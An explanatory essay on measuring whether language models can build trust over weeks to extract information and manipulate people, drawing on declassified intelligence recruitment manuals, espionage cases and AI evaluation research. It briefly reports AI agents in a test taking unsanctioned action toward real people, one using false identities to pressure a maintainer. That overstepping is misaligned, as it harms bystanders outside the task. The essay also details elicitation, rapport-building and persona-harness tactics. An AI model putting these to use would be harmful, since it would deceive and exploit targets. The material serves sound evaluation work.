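# Measuring how well language models can build relationships to extract information and manipulate people

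## What is measured, and how elicitation differs from persuasion

Language models converse well enough to change what people believe and do. AI companies, government institutes and academics test how far this influence goes, partly to find out whether a model could help a fraudster or a spy. Most of these tests last a single conversation, whereas a romance scammer or a case officer (an intelligence employee who recruits and runs human sources) may spend weeks on friendly talk before asking for anything important. Researchers have only recently begun to measure whether a model can build trust gradually in this way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that attention has shifted from mass-produced misleading content toward subtler manipulation, such as emotional exploitation, and that ethical concerns make realistic tests hard to run.

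### The engineer and the stranger

In an invented example, an engineer at a company that makes aircraft sensors gets a message from a stranger who has seen his posts about restoring old radios. They talk about radios for two weeks. In the third week the stranger complains about suppliers who never deliver on time, and the engineer sympathizes, replying that his own project has slipped four months because one component keeps failing. In the fourth week the stranger mentions that he edits a newsletter for investors. He offers $400 for an opinion piece on the industry that uses only public sources, and points out that a byline helps at promotion time. The engineer writes it and is paid. The stranger then asks for a second piece, this time with something readers can't find elsewhere. In the sixth week he asks to see an internal test report, saying he only wants to check a figure.

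The remark about bylines is persuasion, which means changing what someone believes or does by giving reasons they can inspect and reject. The engineer can ask his colleagues whether bylines help. The offer is manipulation because the newsletter does not exist. Manipulation means changing what someone believes or does by deceiving them or exploiting a weakness, which bypasses their judgment. The grumble about suppliers is elicitation, which means getting someone to reveal information in ordinary conversation without their noticing that anyone is seeking it. The FBI's *Elicitation Techniques* defines it in much the same way, but limits it to information that is not readily available.

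In the third week, the stranger (the operator) learned about a failing component from the engineer (the target), whose own beliefs and intentions did not change. Researchers who study persuasion usually ask people to rate an opinion before and after a conversation, and that measure would show no change here. To score elicitation, researchers need to know which facts the operator learned that he could not have looked up. They also need to know whether the target realized that someone was seeking those facts, because a target who realizes this and answers anyway is being interviewed.

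These categories are not always kept separate in practice. The SECURE Center (2025), a US center for research security, describes elicitation as manipulating people into revealing things. That is often fair, since a cover story is a lie, but elicitation can also work without deception. If the stranger really does restore radios and really is fed up with his suppliers, he has obtained the fact without lying. It is therefore safer to record disclosure and deception as separate observations, even when both occur.

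"Persuasion" is harder to define because writers use it in a wider and a narrower sense. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, use it as an umbrella term that covers both "rational persuasion" (facts, sound reasons, trustworthy evidence) and manipulation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses the word only for influence that works through reasons. The narrower sense is more useful for measurement because, in the wider sense, calling a model persuasive doesn't tell us whether it argued or lied. Rational persuasion and manipulation are not always separate in practice, as El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge with the example of a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise but also shames the client's body. Similarly, the stranger's point about bylines is a decent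 argument, but the stranger is only pretending to be an editor.

(One more trap for anyone reading the literature: AI researchers also use "elicitation" for getting a *model* to show what it can do. That has nothing to do with drawing facts out of people.)

The stranger's messages consist of talk about radios, a complaint, a freelance commission and a request to check a figure. Read individually, only the last would concern a security officer, and only if he knew that the report was internal. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) found the same problem with romance-baiting, a fraud in which criminals cultivate a victim for weeks before steering them to a fake investment platform. They put such dialogues through widely used safety filters, which caught 0.0% of them. This is not very surprising, because the filters target explicit categories such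 as hate speech and self-harm, while the supportive talk that builds the trust is, in their phrase, "benign in isolation." Evaluators therefore can't score this behavior message by message, because the harm is in the order of the messages and in what the operator wants from them.

### Three abilities in one

Rapport is the mutual ease, attention and goodwill between two people in conversation. A model can produce a fair amount of it in one session, meaning one continuous conversation. To keep it up across sessions, the model must also remember what the target said days earlier, as he would expect a friend to. El-Sayed and colleagues list trust and rapport among the mechanisms of AI influence, citing the psychologist Robert Cialdini's observation that people agree more readily to requests from someone they like. They also point out that rapport makes people more receptive to honest argument.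 Good tutors have rapport with their students too, so a high rapport score on its own is not evidence of harm.

To draw out information, the operator also has to steer the conversation toward the right subject without seeming to, recognize a valuable detail when it comes up, and combine it with others. Each detail may be harmless alone. News of a four-month delay is gossip, but a competitor or foreign intelligence service would pay to know about the delay, which component is late, and who supplies it. An evaluator therefore has to score the combined information as well as the individual facts.

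Commitment escalation is a series of requests in which agreeing to each small one makes the next, larger one easier to accept. The engineer went from chat to a paid article based on public sources, then to an article with something extra, then to a document. Researchers can measure how far he went and where he would have stopped, but only by comparison with a control group whose members are asked for the document straight away. Some people would have handed it over in the first week, so the six weeks of friendship made no difference to them. Without a control group, researchers would wrongly attribute their compliance to the friendship.

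A model can be good at one of these abilities and still fail at the whole task. It might charm the target but never steer the conversation, or interview well but forget what it learned a few days later. Intelligence services put the abilities in order in what they call the recruitment cycle, the stages by which they find, assess, cultivate, recruit and run a source. Testing each ability separately takes fewer resources, but a high score on each does not guarantee that the model can carry out the full sequence.

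### What the model lacks and the program supplies

A language model by itself takes in text and returns text. It does nothing between calls, has no clock, cannot send a message unprompted, and can use only the text it is given. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes the unaided model as having a finite context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) and weak or absent memory between sessions. The paper adds that the model tends to rework a long procedure each time instead of following it consistently. A six-week friendship requires memory, a stable persona, a sense of timing and a plan, and the unaided model is weak in all of these.

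Engineers supply these with an ordinary program outside the model that controls what text the model receives and when. This program is usually called a harness, and the model and harness together make an agent. Gressel and colleagues had to build one because people can tell they are talking to a chatbot if it answers instantly and never starts a conversation. Each morning, their program assembled the model's input: the persona's backstory, an agenda for the day, a summary of every earlier day, and the last 20 messages. The program also detected long silences and had a model judge whether the person seemed open to hearing more before it sent anything. It delayed replies and kept the persona offline overnight.

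The researchers supplied the agenda, which they derived from real scammers' playbooks. Their experiment showed that a model can carry out a seven-day plan, but it did not test whether a model could have drawn up the plan or abandoned it when the target turned out to be a different sort of person. An evaluator should report which of the four needs the model met and which a human or a program met for it.

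Storing a memory also doesn't guarantee that the model will act on it. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) argues that systems of this kind all depend on the model following whatever the program retrieves, and that models systematically fail to do this over long sessions. If so, a model might say its persona has two sisters in the first week and none in the fourth. Such contradictions are easy to count in a transcript and worth counting, because a target who notices one may stop trusting everything else the persona says.

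An evaluator always tests a model in some harness. A poor result from a bare chat window is weak evidence of what a determined operator could build around the same model, and comparing two models is fair only if both run in the same harness.

### Propensity, efficacy and uplift

Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative tactics, and efficacy is how much the target's beliefs, disclosures or actions change as a result. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) makes the same distinction, defining efficacy as whether the AI succeeds in changing minds.

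Propensity, or how often a model uses manipulative tactics, does not track efficacy, or how much the model changes what people believe and do. Counting tactics in a transcript is easy, but it can't replace measuring efficacy, which takes human participants and a comparison group. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) found manipulative cues in 30.3% of a model's replies when it was told to use them and in 8.8% when it was given only a hidden goal, yet often found no significant difference between the two conditions in what participants went on to believe or do. A clumsy appeal to guilt counts toward propensity though it may only annoy the target, while a good argument that changes someone's mind doesn't count.

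The gap could be even wider for elicitation. The cues in that study included appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency, and a patient, curious listener uses none of them. A checklist of such cues would not flag the stranger's grumble about suppliers, so a model could score close to zero on propensity and still learn which component is failing.

Uplift is how much better an operator does with the model than without it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define it as a ratio:

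U = HAI / H

H is how well people perform alone, with search engines and the other tools they would normally have, and HAI is how well they perform with the model's help. Suppose operators get a particular fact from 6 of 60 targets when working alone and from 15 of 60 when working with a model. U is then 25% divided by 10%, or 2.5. Vaccaro and colleagues also call for a condition in which the AI works alone. If the model alone gets the fact from 24 of 60 targets, adding the human lowers the success rate from 40% to 25%. To capture this, they divide HAI by the better of the two solo results, which gives 25% over 40%, or about 0.6. A ratio under 1 means that the pair does worse than its stronger member.

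High efficacy does not imply high uplift. A model that gets the fact from 40% of targets adds nothing for a veteran case officer who already succeeds with 40%, but it adds a lot for a novice who succeeds with 5%. Even a model that can't maintain a friendship may still provide uplift by translating for an operator who doesn't speak the target's language.

The ratio U needs careful interpretation in this domain. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest planning sample sizes around the smallest effect that would matter for safety, and give U of at least 5 as an example. But if unaided operators already succeed with a quarter of their targets, U cannot exceed 4, however good the model is. When H is zero, the ratio is infinite, and they treat that as a sign of a wholly new capability. That is reasonable for a novice attempting gene synthesis, but in a small trial of conversation, H can be zero by luck.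 Operators with a true success rate of 10% have about a one in eight chance of failing with all of 20 targets.

The choice of unit matters even more. If an operator uses a model to run thirty friendships at once, with the same success rate in each as before, U is 1 per conversation and 30 per working day. A scam business's income depends on the second figure, but a study that reports only success per target would miss it.

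*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main label because the term implies an improvement that the evidence may not show, and because different communities use it to mean different things. The first objection is a good one, since U can fall below 1, as it might for an experienced recruiter who has to work with a model's stilted drafts.

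### Who wants the information

Which of these numbers matters depends on the threat model, meaning who would do the harm and how. In one, the stranger is a person who misuses an AI by having it write his messages or handle the whole conversation. In the other, the AI pursues a goal of its own and befriends the engineer without being asked.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which sets out the dangerous capabilities the company tests for, separates misuse from misalignment (roughly, a model acting against its developers' intentions) and classifies harmful manipulation as misuse. Its threshold concerns a model that can substantially change beliefs and behavior "over the course of interactions with the model," which could include a relationship lasting weeks. The *International AI Safety Report* makes a similar distinction, placing manipulation under malicious use and loss of control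 under malfunctions, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*.

For misuse, uplift is the natural measure because it shows how much the person gains. When a model acts for itself, there is no operator, so H and the ratio are undefined. The relevant measures are then how well the model does alone and whether it uses these methods without being prompted.

Some real incidents are neither quite misuse nor quite a model pursuing a goal of its own. The UK's AI Security Institute disclosed in its *Incident Report* that agents in a cybersecurity test had taken unsanctioned action toward real people. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes one that used false identities to press a software maintainer, who refused. That agent seems to have been pursuing the task its testers had set, but by means nobody requested. An evaluator can look for this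 middle case by giving a model an innocent-sounding objective and no instructions about method. A test that orders the model to manipulate shows what a bad operator could get out of it, but very little about what it would do unasked.

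## What declassified recruitment manuals teach

Intelligence services train officers to do what the stranger did to the engineer, usually more slowly, and some of their teaching texts are now public. *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment* (Burkett, 2013), published in the CIA's journal, gives the clearest outline. It divides the recruitment cycle into six stages: spotting, assessing, developing, recruiting, handling, and either passing the source to another officer or ending contact. Burkett calls the recruited person an agent, but we use "source" to avoid confusion with AI agents. Texts from the KGB, which handled Soviet civilian intelligence and security, and the GRU, which handled Soviet military intelligence, describe much of what made officers continue or back off.

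### From spotting to handing over

Spotting starts from something a government wants to know, and the officer looks for a person who has the answer or will have it later. *The Practice of Recruiting Americans in the USA and Third Countries*, a KGB textbook by Bruslov, Skvortsov and colleagues, lists as candidates government employees with clearances, journalists, staff of technical firms, and students at the institutions that supply government bodies with recruits. The officer should drop anyone without present or future access to the information, however willing they are. In the lecture *Work With Walk-ins*, Serov (1962), the head of the GRU, says that the desperate unemployed people who offered their services at Soviet embassies were generally useless.

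The officer also has to recognize a valuable answer, or he won't report it. Mulligan (2026), in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, doubts that most case officers would take notice if someone mentioned extreme ultraviolet lithography (a way of making advanced chips). A language model should do better, since it knows some of the jargon of almost every field.

At the assessment stage, the officer checks whether the person has the access he seems to have and begins to work out what might persuade him to cooperate. Bruslov and colleagues' grounds for recruiting a government employee include sympathy for the Soviet Union, resentment of how the government treats its staff, and confirmed money trouble. An inconsistent story is the sign to stop. Serov describes visitors who offered an embassy an invention but, in detailed conversation, showed they knew little about it. Counterintelligence (the people who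 catch spies) had sent them to see which embassy staff would respond to the offer.

Recruiters can also give up on a prospect too readily. Until shortly before Serov's lecture, GRU officers treated nearly every volunteer as a trap and turned him away, and they told Moscow only when it was too late to correct a mistake. A test that counts only the targets a model won over would therefore miss the good prospects it dropped.

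Development takes the most patience. The officer builds the relationship, keeps assessing the target, and tests whether he will respond to small requests for information. In Burkett's account, the officer progresses from associate to friend, and then to sounding board and confidant. Recruiters in the OSS, the CIA's wartime predecessor, learned to let concrete suggestions come from the target at first and to keep a way out in case he refused. The classic sign to go on is the target's handing over a first nonpublic item, such as Burkett's example of an internal telephone directory. The directory itself matters little, but it shows the officer that the target will hand over something he shouldn't.

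The KGB's *Some Aspects of Training the Operative for Psychological Influence of Foreigners* (English edition 2022), a leaked training text, warns that a target sometimes agrees under pressure and then starts avoiding the operative. This avoidance is a sign to slow down, but it is easy to miss because it comes after the meeting. Agreement at the end of a conversation therefore means little until the target turns up for the next one, which a single-session test cannot measure.

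Early on, the officer also uses elicitation on his own sources, hiding what he is after even from people who are already helping him. According to The Interpreter's *Notes on Recruitment of Agents' Networks*, one KGB manual told recruiters not to reveal to a helper which lead they were following, at least until they had vetted him. Instead, they were to ask him to list and describe his friends.

Recruitment proper is when the officer asks for secret cooperation. He wants to know whether the target will agree to it and keep to it. Serov complains of officers who rush this stage to "get a good mark." He offers a better model in the case of M, who came to a Soviet embassy in Europe to sell NATO documents. M disliked the Soviet Union and wanted a purely commercial arrangement, one item at a time. His case officer took an interest in his family and home life, became friendly with him, and learned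 his exact job and address. M began to deliver top secret material regularly and became a real source so gradually that nobody could say at which meeting it happened.

A 1989 KGB manual, which The Daily Beast's *Revealed* quotes at length, describes a harsher method. Recruiters were to give a new source tasks that broke the laws or moral norms of his country, partly to confirm that he was ready and partly to make later refusal "impossible or difficult." Burkett explains the telephone directory differently, as an appeal to the target's wish to be consistent, and says that it need not be a step toward blackmail. The two methods look alike from the outside, because in both the target hands over one thing and then another, whether from a wish to be consistent or from fear. A harmless proxy task can reproduce only the wish to be consistent, because nobody fears prison over a harmless task.

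Once the source starts working, the officer wants to know how much influence he has over the source. Burkett suggests checking five things: whether the source says where he gets his information, whether he has tried to put subjects off limits, whether he admits when he doesn't know something and takes reasonable risks to find out, whether he knowingly hands over things that would get him into trouble, and how closely he follows instructions. All five concern the source's conduct, so they are more useful to an evaluator than asking how much the source likes the officer.

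An officer should suspend contact when a source stops producing or makes too many mistakes. In practice, good material can outweigh the warning signs. Serov describes D, a gambler who missed appointments, came to meetings drunk and issued ultimatums for money. The GRU kept him on because his documents were very valuable.

In the last stage, the officer either passes his authority over the source to a successor or ends contact. A source whose relationship was with the officer rather than the service may not take the same risks for the successor. A similar problem can arise with AI, since an operator can replace the model behind a persona overnight and leave the persona unchanged. Officers often end contact because it has become dangerous. The GRU dropped one promising aviation specialist after a warning from Moscow. Serov blames his own officers, whose phone calls and meetings at the air attaché's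 house and office had evidently attracted the attention of counterintelligence.

### MICE and RASCLS

Burkett writes that case officers explain why people spy with money, ideology, compromise and ego, or MICE. Compromise covers blackmail and other coercion, and some officers say the E stands for excitement. Burkett cites a study of 104 Americans caught spying between 1947 and 1989, in which the share who said they did it for money rose from 47% in the first 32 years to 74% in the 1980s.

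Burkett nevertheless thinks MICE has outlived its usefulness, mostly because it explains how a source starts spying better than why he continues. A debt or a grudge may lead someone into espionage but not keep him spying for decades. An officer who believes that money explains everything may also treat a committed source as hired help. Burkett quotes Christopher Felix, an operations officer after the Second World War, who had seen colleagues cut off funds to enforce discipline and get highly unreliable information as a result. Coerced sources are often worse, because they are resentful and do just enough to avoid punishment. Burkett also worries that officers who use MICE, and so spend their careers looking for weaknesses, may come to see their sources as flawed human beings who need controlling. Many targets now work outside governments and have competing loyalties to family, tribe, religion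 and nation.

His replacement is RASCLS, which stands for the six principles of influence that Robert Cialdini described in the 1980s.

| Principle | The idea | Burkett's use of it in recruitment |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocation | People feel they should return a favor | The officer helps with a small problem early on |
| Authority | People defer to standing and expertise | The officer's cover job, and later his knowledge of security |
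| Scarcity | People want what may soon be gone | The officer presents the offer as a fleeting chance |
| Commitment and consistency | People try to act in line with what they have already said or done | The first nonpublic item prepares the way for the next |
| Liking | People warm to those who resemble and praise them | Shared interests and background, and flattery |
| Social proof | People look to what others do | The officer mentions others who made the same choice |

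Burkett's main example is Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1985. Ames was trying to avoid bankruptcy and meant to sell information once, for $50,000. Victor Cherkashin of the KGB paid him, then told him that his safety was the KGB's only concern and that it could hardly protect him without knowing who might inform on him. Ames then wrote down the name of almost every CIA source in the Soviet Union. Burkett believes that neither money nor fear of exposure fully explains why he did so.

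That is less convincing than it sounds. Ames asked Cherkashin to make sure that the people on the list learned nothing about him, so fear of exposure, which MICE includes, does explain a good deal. MICE also describes what the target wants or fears, while RASCLS describes what the operator does, so both can apply to a source who spies for money and stays because he likes the man who pays him. Burkett describes Pyotr Popov, a GRU officer who began selling secrets to the CIA in 1953, in almost those terms. Popov needed money to support both a wife and a mistress, and his case officer strongly reminded him of his older brother.

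Burkett also prefers RASCLS because its principles rest on decades of experiments, which is a fair point. But selling someone chocolate bars, one of his examples, is very different from persuading them to commit treason, and he makes that connection by explaining famous cases after the fact. He does not compare officers who learned one framework with officers who learned the other. For measurement, RASCLS is most useful as a list of tactics to count when scoring a model's propensity.

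### The KGB's textbook on Americans

Bruslov and colleagues wrote for inexperienced officers and illustrated their advice with real operations, changing the names of people and places. The English version in the CIA's online reading room is abridged. Its editor cut the Communist polemics and summarized or dropped passages that seemed repetitive, and one page of the editor's copy was illegible. The manual is almost certainly genuine, because the FBI identified some of the Americans whose names had been changed.

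Accounts of its origins conflict. ClearanceJobs, a trade site for people with security clearances, credits the CIA with the translation. According to the document itself, the unnamed "Western security service" that obtained the manual also translated it. The Daily Beast's *Inside the KGB Playbook to Recruit Americans* traces the manual's publication to an appendix in a 1974 book by the reporter John Barron. The CIA did translate a KGB manual with a very similar title, *The Recruitment of Americans in the United States and Abroad*. A CIA official dates that manual to 1962 in a February 1968 memo, *KGB Training Manual on Operations Against Americans*. A second CIA memo with the same title, from June, records that about 1,740 copies had gone out. The two manuals may be versions of one text, but neither memo establishes whether they are.

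One case in the textbook, retold by The Daily Beast, resembles the engineer's, including the paid article. "Beys" worked for the Voice of America, the US government's broadcaster. A KGB officer struck up a conversation with him in a drugstore and offered to bring him a book he wanted. Beys invited the officer to dinner, criticized the West, and mentioned that he published articles against US foreign policy under a pen name. The officer placed one of these articles in a Soviet journal, and Beys received $100. Later Beys reported that the FBI had questioned him and that he had denied knowing any foreigners. They were out of contact for weeks, then Beys came back and asked for more money because of the risk.

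By then the KGB had good reason to suspect that Beys was a plant. His politics did not fit his job, his wife's job at an embassy looked like extra bait, and he had volunteered the articles. The KGB persisted, and Beys supplied a report on US plans in the Middle East and details of the Voice of America's structure and finances, which proved reliable. The same signs fit a nervous sympathizer equally well, and only the material he delivered later showed which he was, so anyone who scored the early conversations alone would have had to guess.

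The KGB's text on psychological influence explains the theory behind such cases. It ranks persuasion above coercion and describes persuasion in four steps: study the target closely, find out what he wants and what stands in his way, establish trust, and offer him a way to get what he wants. Ideally the target persuades himself, which makes the change last longer. Much of this is manipulation in the stricter sense, because the operative hides why he is interested in the target.

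### Why manuals are weak evidence

Burkett and the KGB text both put trust ahead of coercion, but this agreement between rival services may not be independent confirmation. The KGB text draws mainly on open Soviet and foreign literature and reproduces the pyramid of needs familiar from Western psychology, so the two services may agree simply because they read the same psychologists. The KGB was also inconsistent, since its 1989 manual recommends tasks that make it hard for a source to back out.

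Manuals record what intelligence services taught, but the services do not always know why they teach it. CIA trainees learned to bring food and drink to every meeting. According to Burkett, instructors did not encourage trainees to ask why, and one who did would probably hear that it built rapport or that the instructor had learned it that way himself.

The February 1968 CIA memo reports that Soviet intelligence activity abroad matched the manual. This shows that officers followed the manual, but not that its methods worked. Success also depended on the opposing side's defenses. In a 1988 review, summarized in The Interpreter's *Notes on False Flags in US Institutions in North Africa* (2018), the KGB acknowledged that US officials were becoming harder to recruit as American counterintelligence grew stronger.

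These texts describe many cases, such as those of Beys and M, but don't record how many people refused to keep meeting a recruiter. Serov is unusually candid about blunders, but most are security lapses, such as using the telephone, rather than friendships that produced nothing. Some of the teaching is guesswork or prejudice. The KGB text claims, without giving figures, that low-ranking employees aged 36 to 45 are the most vulnerable, and it lists homosexuality among the causes of emotional instability. Bruslov and colleagues write that the American "soberly regards money as the sole means of ensuring personal freedom."

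Even sound advice might not transfer to text chat. The officers in these texts met people in drugstores, hotel rooms and moving cars. They bought dinner, watched faces and handed over cash, and a government paid them to spend months on one person. A model working through text can do little of this. But it can keep up small talk for months with almost no effort, so the patience that Serov had to urge on his officers comes easily to a model. The manuals are a good source of ideas about what to test, but they don't show how large an effect to expect.

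### Could a machine be a case officer?

Practitioners disagree about how much of this work AI can take over. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank, makes an ambitious case in *The Digital Case Officer* (2025), arguing that AI can now assist at every stage of the cycle. The paper draws on workshops with former intelligence officers, lawyers and people from the AI industry. In its account, AI could pick out people by their access and grievances, keep up hundreds of friendly conversations at once under believable personas, draft the pitch, and advise the source on security afterward. An accountable human would still make the final decision to recruit and approve the riskier steps.

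In SCSP's illustration, set in 2028, a system contacts a researcher at a foreign ministry through a technical message board. They exchange messages for a week, he offers a secure way to keep talking, and a human officer takes over. (A language model wrote this story, so it is no evidence that the thing can be done.)

SCSP expects the AI to build trust over long conversations in the middle of the cycle, and thinks a target might come to see it as a particularly understanding friend. Yet SCSP also writes that winning the trust needed for someone to betray their country is a process "that an algorithm cannot perform." Both could be true if treason takes more trust than friendship, but SCSP supports the second claim with little beyond the conviction of practitioners, including a former head of MI6 who called the bond between officer and source "stubbornly human." SCSP also imagines a model that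 never forgets a detail or slips in its cover story, which is optimistic because current agents do not reliably act on what they have stored. SCSP acknowledges that even a flawless model would carry a risk, because a source who discovers that he has been risking his life for a machine may feel betrayed and stop cooperating.

Mulligan, a RAND researcher and former CIA case officer, argues that intelligence from human sources will become more valuable for three reasons. First, AI will make technical collection, such as satellite imagery and intercepts, cheap enough for everyone, so the advantage will come from information only a person can find out. He compares this to betting on horses, where statistical models once made their users rich, but now every serious bettor has one and judgment provides the edge again. Second, AI will flood electronic channels with fakes. If a country hides its real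 phone calls among ten times as many fake ones, a human source may be the only way to tell which are real. Third, if people can no longer trust electronic messages, old methods such as the dead drop (leaving material at a hidden spot for someone else to collect) become useful again.

All of this could be true even if AI were good at making friends. Mulligan accepts that it already rivals humans at persuasion in "specific, bounded settings." He would have a model coach officers before meetings and perhaps handle first contact with people who walk in off the street. He also expects AI to help fabricators, people who pose as sources and sell invented secrets. Few people can keep up such a persona for long, and a model lowers the skill required. Keeping up a persona is close to the ability SCSP wants to use, but fabricators would use it on case officers.

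Mulligan's argument would therefore hold even if a machine recruited better than people do, because it is about the value of what sources know, not who befriends them. Only his point about trust counts directly against the digital case officer. He argues that a listener who cannot tell whether a message persuades her because it is true or because its author is skilled should give it less weight. As AI gets better at tailoring messages, this applies more to anything that does not reach her in person. If people become warier in this way, an AI recruiter will lose some targets at the first message, and so will a human officer who writes to them online.

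## What espionage cases show about slow recruitment

Court records and official histories show what some officers did, in places almost day by day, while manuals only describe what they should do. Gabriele Gast, a West German, met her recruiter in person and fell in love with him. Jun Wei Yeo found Americans online and later met at least one of them in person. Jinchao Wei and David Slater communicated with their contacts entirely or mostly through messages, so their cases are the most relevant to language models.

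### Gabriele Gast and the Romeo method

East Germany's foreign intelligence service, a branch of the Stasi (the Ministry for State Security), used charming agents, later nicknamed Romeos, to start love affairs with women who might supply secrets. Gast was a conservative doctoral student who visited East Germany in the summer of 1968 to study the political role of women there. She met a man who called himself Karl-Heinz Schmidt and said he was a car mechanic, and they began a romance. When her research trips no longer gave them enough time together, he brought in a friend who might help.

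The two men told her at a hotel in East Berlin that they worked for the Stasi, and that their superiors suspected her of spying on Schmidt for West Germany. They said a little cooperation would ease the suspicion. They asked her for the names of some students and gossip about her professors, and asked whether she knew anyone in the West German army. The Stasi then trained her in secret communications and told her to get a fellow student to meet an agent posing as a financial consultant. She and Schmidt became engaged in 1970.

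Gast had no access to secrets when the Stasi found her. She began photographing papers when she took a job at a research institute in Munich. In November 1973, more than five years after she met Schmidt, she joined West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND. She eventually became deputy head of its Soviet section and passed on copies of 49 detailed reports. She never accepted payment. When she tried to stop in 1980, she was told that she would also have to stop meeting Schmidt, and she carried on. West German authorities arrested her in September 1990, after a former Stasi officer gave her away, and a Bavarian court sentenced her to six years and nine months.

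Her move from gossip to intelligence reports looks like commitment escalation, but fear could explain it just as well, because from the first favor onward she risked losing Schmidt if she refused. Her attachment may also have been to particular people. In memoirs quoted by the German publisher Eulenspiegel, a later head of the service recalls that he wanted to meet her when he took over but she declined, for reasons he did not know.

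### Jun Wei Yeo's fake consultancy

Yeo, a Singaporean doctoral student, was himself recruited before he began recruiting others. According to the US Justice Department's *Statement of Offense*, whose facts Yeo accepted, people who claimed to represent Chinese think tanks offered him money for political reports after he gave a talk in Beijing in 2015. He came to understand that at least four of them were intelligence operatives. They handled him in person, and he met one about 20 times and another about 25 times.

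Yeo tried the same approach on Americans, but he looked for them online. Around 2018, on an operative's instructions, he set up a fake consulting company under the name of a real US firm and advertised jobs. He later told investigators that he received more than 400 resumes, 90% of them from military and government personnel with security clearances. He also searched a professional networking site, whose algorithm kept suggesting new contacts. His handlers told him to find out whether each target was unhappy at work, short of money or supporting children, and whether they got on well with him.

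The statement describes three Americans who gave him information. One was a civilian working on the F-35B fighter program who confided that he had money troubles. Another, at the State Department, wrote about a serving cabinet member for $1,000 or $2,000 and worried that he would lose his pension if he were discovered. The statement mentions no meetings with either man.

The third was an Army officer at the Pentagon who had answered the job advertisement. Yeo contacted him through a social networking app and then met him several times in the United States, where the officer told him that his tours in Afghanistan had traumatized him. The officer's first favor was a report on how an American withdrawal from Afghanistan would affect China, which Yeo said was for clients in Asia. Yeo paid at least $2,000 for it into the officer's wife's account. In November 2019, no more than about two years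 after the advertisement appeared, Yeo flew to the United States to tell the officer whom he really worked for and to ask for classified material. Law enforcement stopped him at the airport. Yeo was sentenced to 14 months in prison (US Justice Department, *Singaporean National Sentenced to 14 Months in Prison*).

We know how Yeo prepared the officer for the request, but not how the officer would have answered. The officer had confided in Yeo, written for him and taken his money, but he might still have refused and reported Yeo.

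### The Five Eyes warning

On June 3, 2026, the security agencies of the Five Eyes (an intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that China's military intelligence services were using much the same method. The joint bulletin, the partnership's first of its kind, concerned thousands of advertisements, according to The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders*.

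The FBI's *Safeguarding Our Secrets*, the American edition of the bulletin, describes the usual sequence. A recruiter for a cover company advertises for an analyst, ranks the resumes by likely access to sensitive information, and may interview the candidate by video. The candidate writes a trial report on a topic such as trade or Indo-Pacific defense, then hears that the client needs more privileged information for the next one. At some point the recruiter moves the conversation to an encrypted app. The candidate earns from a few hundred to several thousand dollars per report, often paid from the account of someone they have never met.

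Yeo meant to reveal his employer before he asked for secrets. Other recruiters may never reveal theirs, according to the Canadian edition of CSIS's *Safeguarding our secrets*, because the target can then deny knowing who the employer was. A person could then go from writing a harmless essay to supplying confidential material without having to decide to work for a foreign state.

A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in London called the allegation "entirely fabricated," Asia Times reported. The bulletin says that such activity has led to prosecutions and job losses, but it doesn't give the number of applicants who handed anything over. Wei's and Slater's contacts seem to have done human intelligence work remotely, although Jonna Mendez, a former CIA chief of disguise, told Asia Times that nobody can: "You can't do it from an armchair."

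### Two recruitments by message

On February 14, 2022, a Chinese intelligence officer contacted Wei, a 21- or 22-year-old sailor on the USS Essex, over social media, posing as a naval enthusiast who worked for a state-owned shipbuilder. By February 22 the officer had offered Wei $500 to walk the pier and report which ships were in dock, according to the US Justice Department's *Former U.S. Navy Sailor Sentenced to 200 Months for Spying for China*. Wei told a friend in the Navy that he was "on the radar of a China intelligence organization" and that this was obviously espionage. The friend suggested deleting the contact. The next day Wei moved the conversation to an encrypted app he thought was safer and began to spy.

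From March, Wei sent the officer photographs and videos of the Essex, told him where other ships were, and described their faults and his own ship's weapons. He also sold him about 60 technical manuals, at least 30 of them in a single deal. He received more than $12,000 over 18 months. As they got to know each other, Wei called the officer "Big Brother Andy," and the officer offered Wei and his mother a trip to China. Agents arrested Wei in August 2023, and a court sentenced him to 200 months in prison. The two communicated mostly by text, but the evidence at trial also included phone calls and voice messages.

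The recruitment was quick and involved hardly any elicitation, because Wei understood within eight days what the officer wanted. The cover story fooled him only briefly, if at all, and he had recently had Navy training on how to spot foreign recruiters. An evaluator who assumes that an operation fails once the target becomes suspicious would have counted this one as a failure in its second week. The friendship seems to have grown after the first paid task, so it may have helped keep Wei involved without being the reason he started.

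Slater's case fits elicitation better. He was a retired Army lieutenant colonel working as a civilian Air Force employee at US Strategic Command in Nebraska, where he attended classified briefings on Russia's war in Ukraine. From about February 2022 he exchanged emails and messages with someone on a foreign dating site who claimed to be a woman in Ukraine. The US Justice Department's *Indictment* (2024) quotes nine of her messages. On March 7 she asked whether he believed a report, attributed to American intelligence, of how many Russian troops were in Ukraine. On March 11 she asked what was on the screens "in the special room." On March 15 she remarked that he had told her about NATO members traveling by train before it was on the news, and called him "my secret informant love."

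Slater sent her secret information about military targets on March 28, three weeks after the first message quoted, and about Russian capabilities on April 13. He admitted conspiring to pass on secrets, according to the US Justice Department's *Air Force Employee Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy*. AP's *Retired US Army officer sentenced to nearly 6 years* (2025) reports a sentence of 70 months and a $25,000 fine.

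A woman living through an invasion might well ask a boyfriend in the American military most of these questions. They would be hard to flag one at a time, although "secret informant" makes it fairly plain that both of them knew he shouldn't be answering. The court papers don't mention any payment, and they don't establish who she was or that she worked for an intelligence service. Prosecutors quoted the lines that helped to prove a crime and left out Slater's replies and the rest of the conversation. The record therefore doesn't show how much affectionate talk came before each question, which someone measuring rapport would most want to know.

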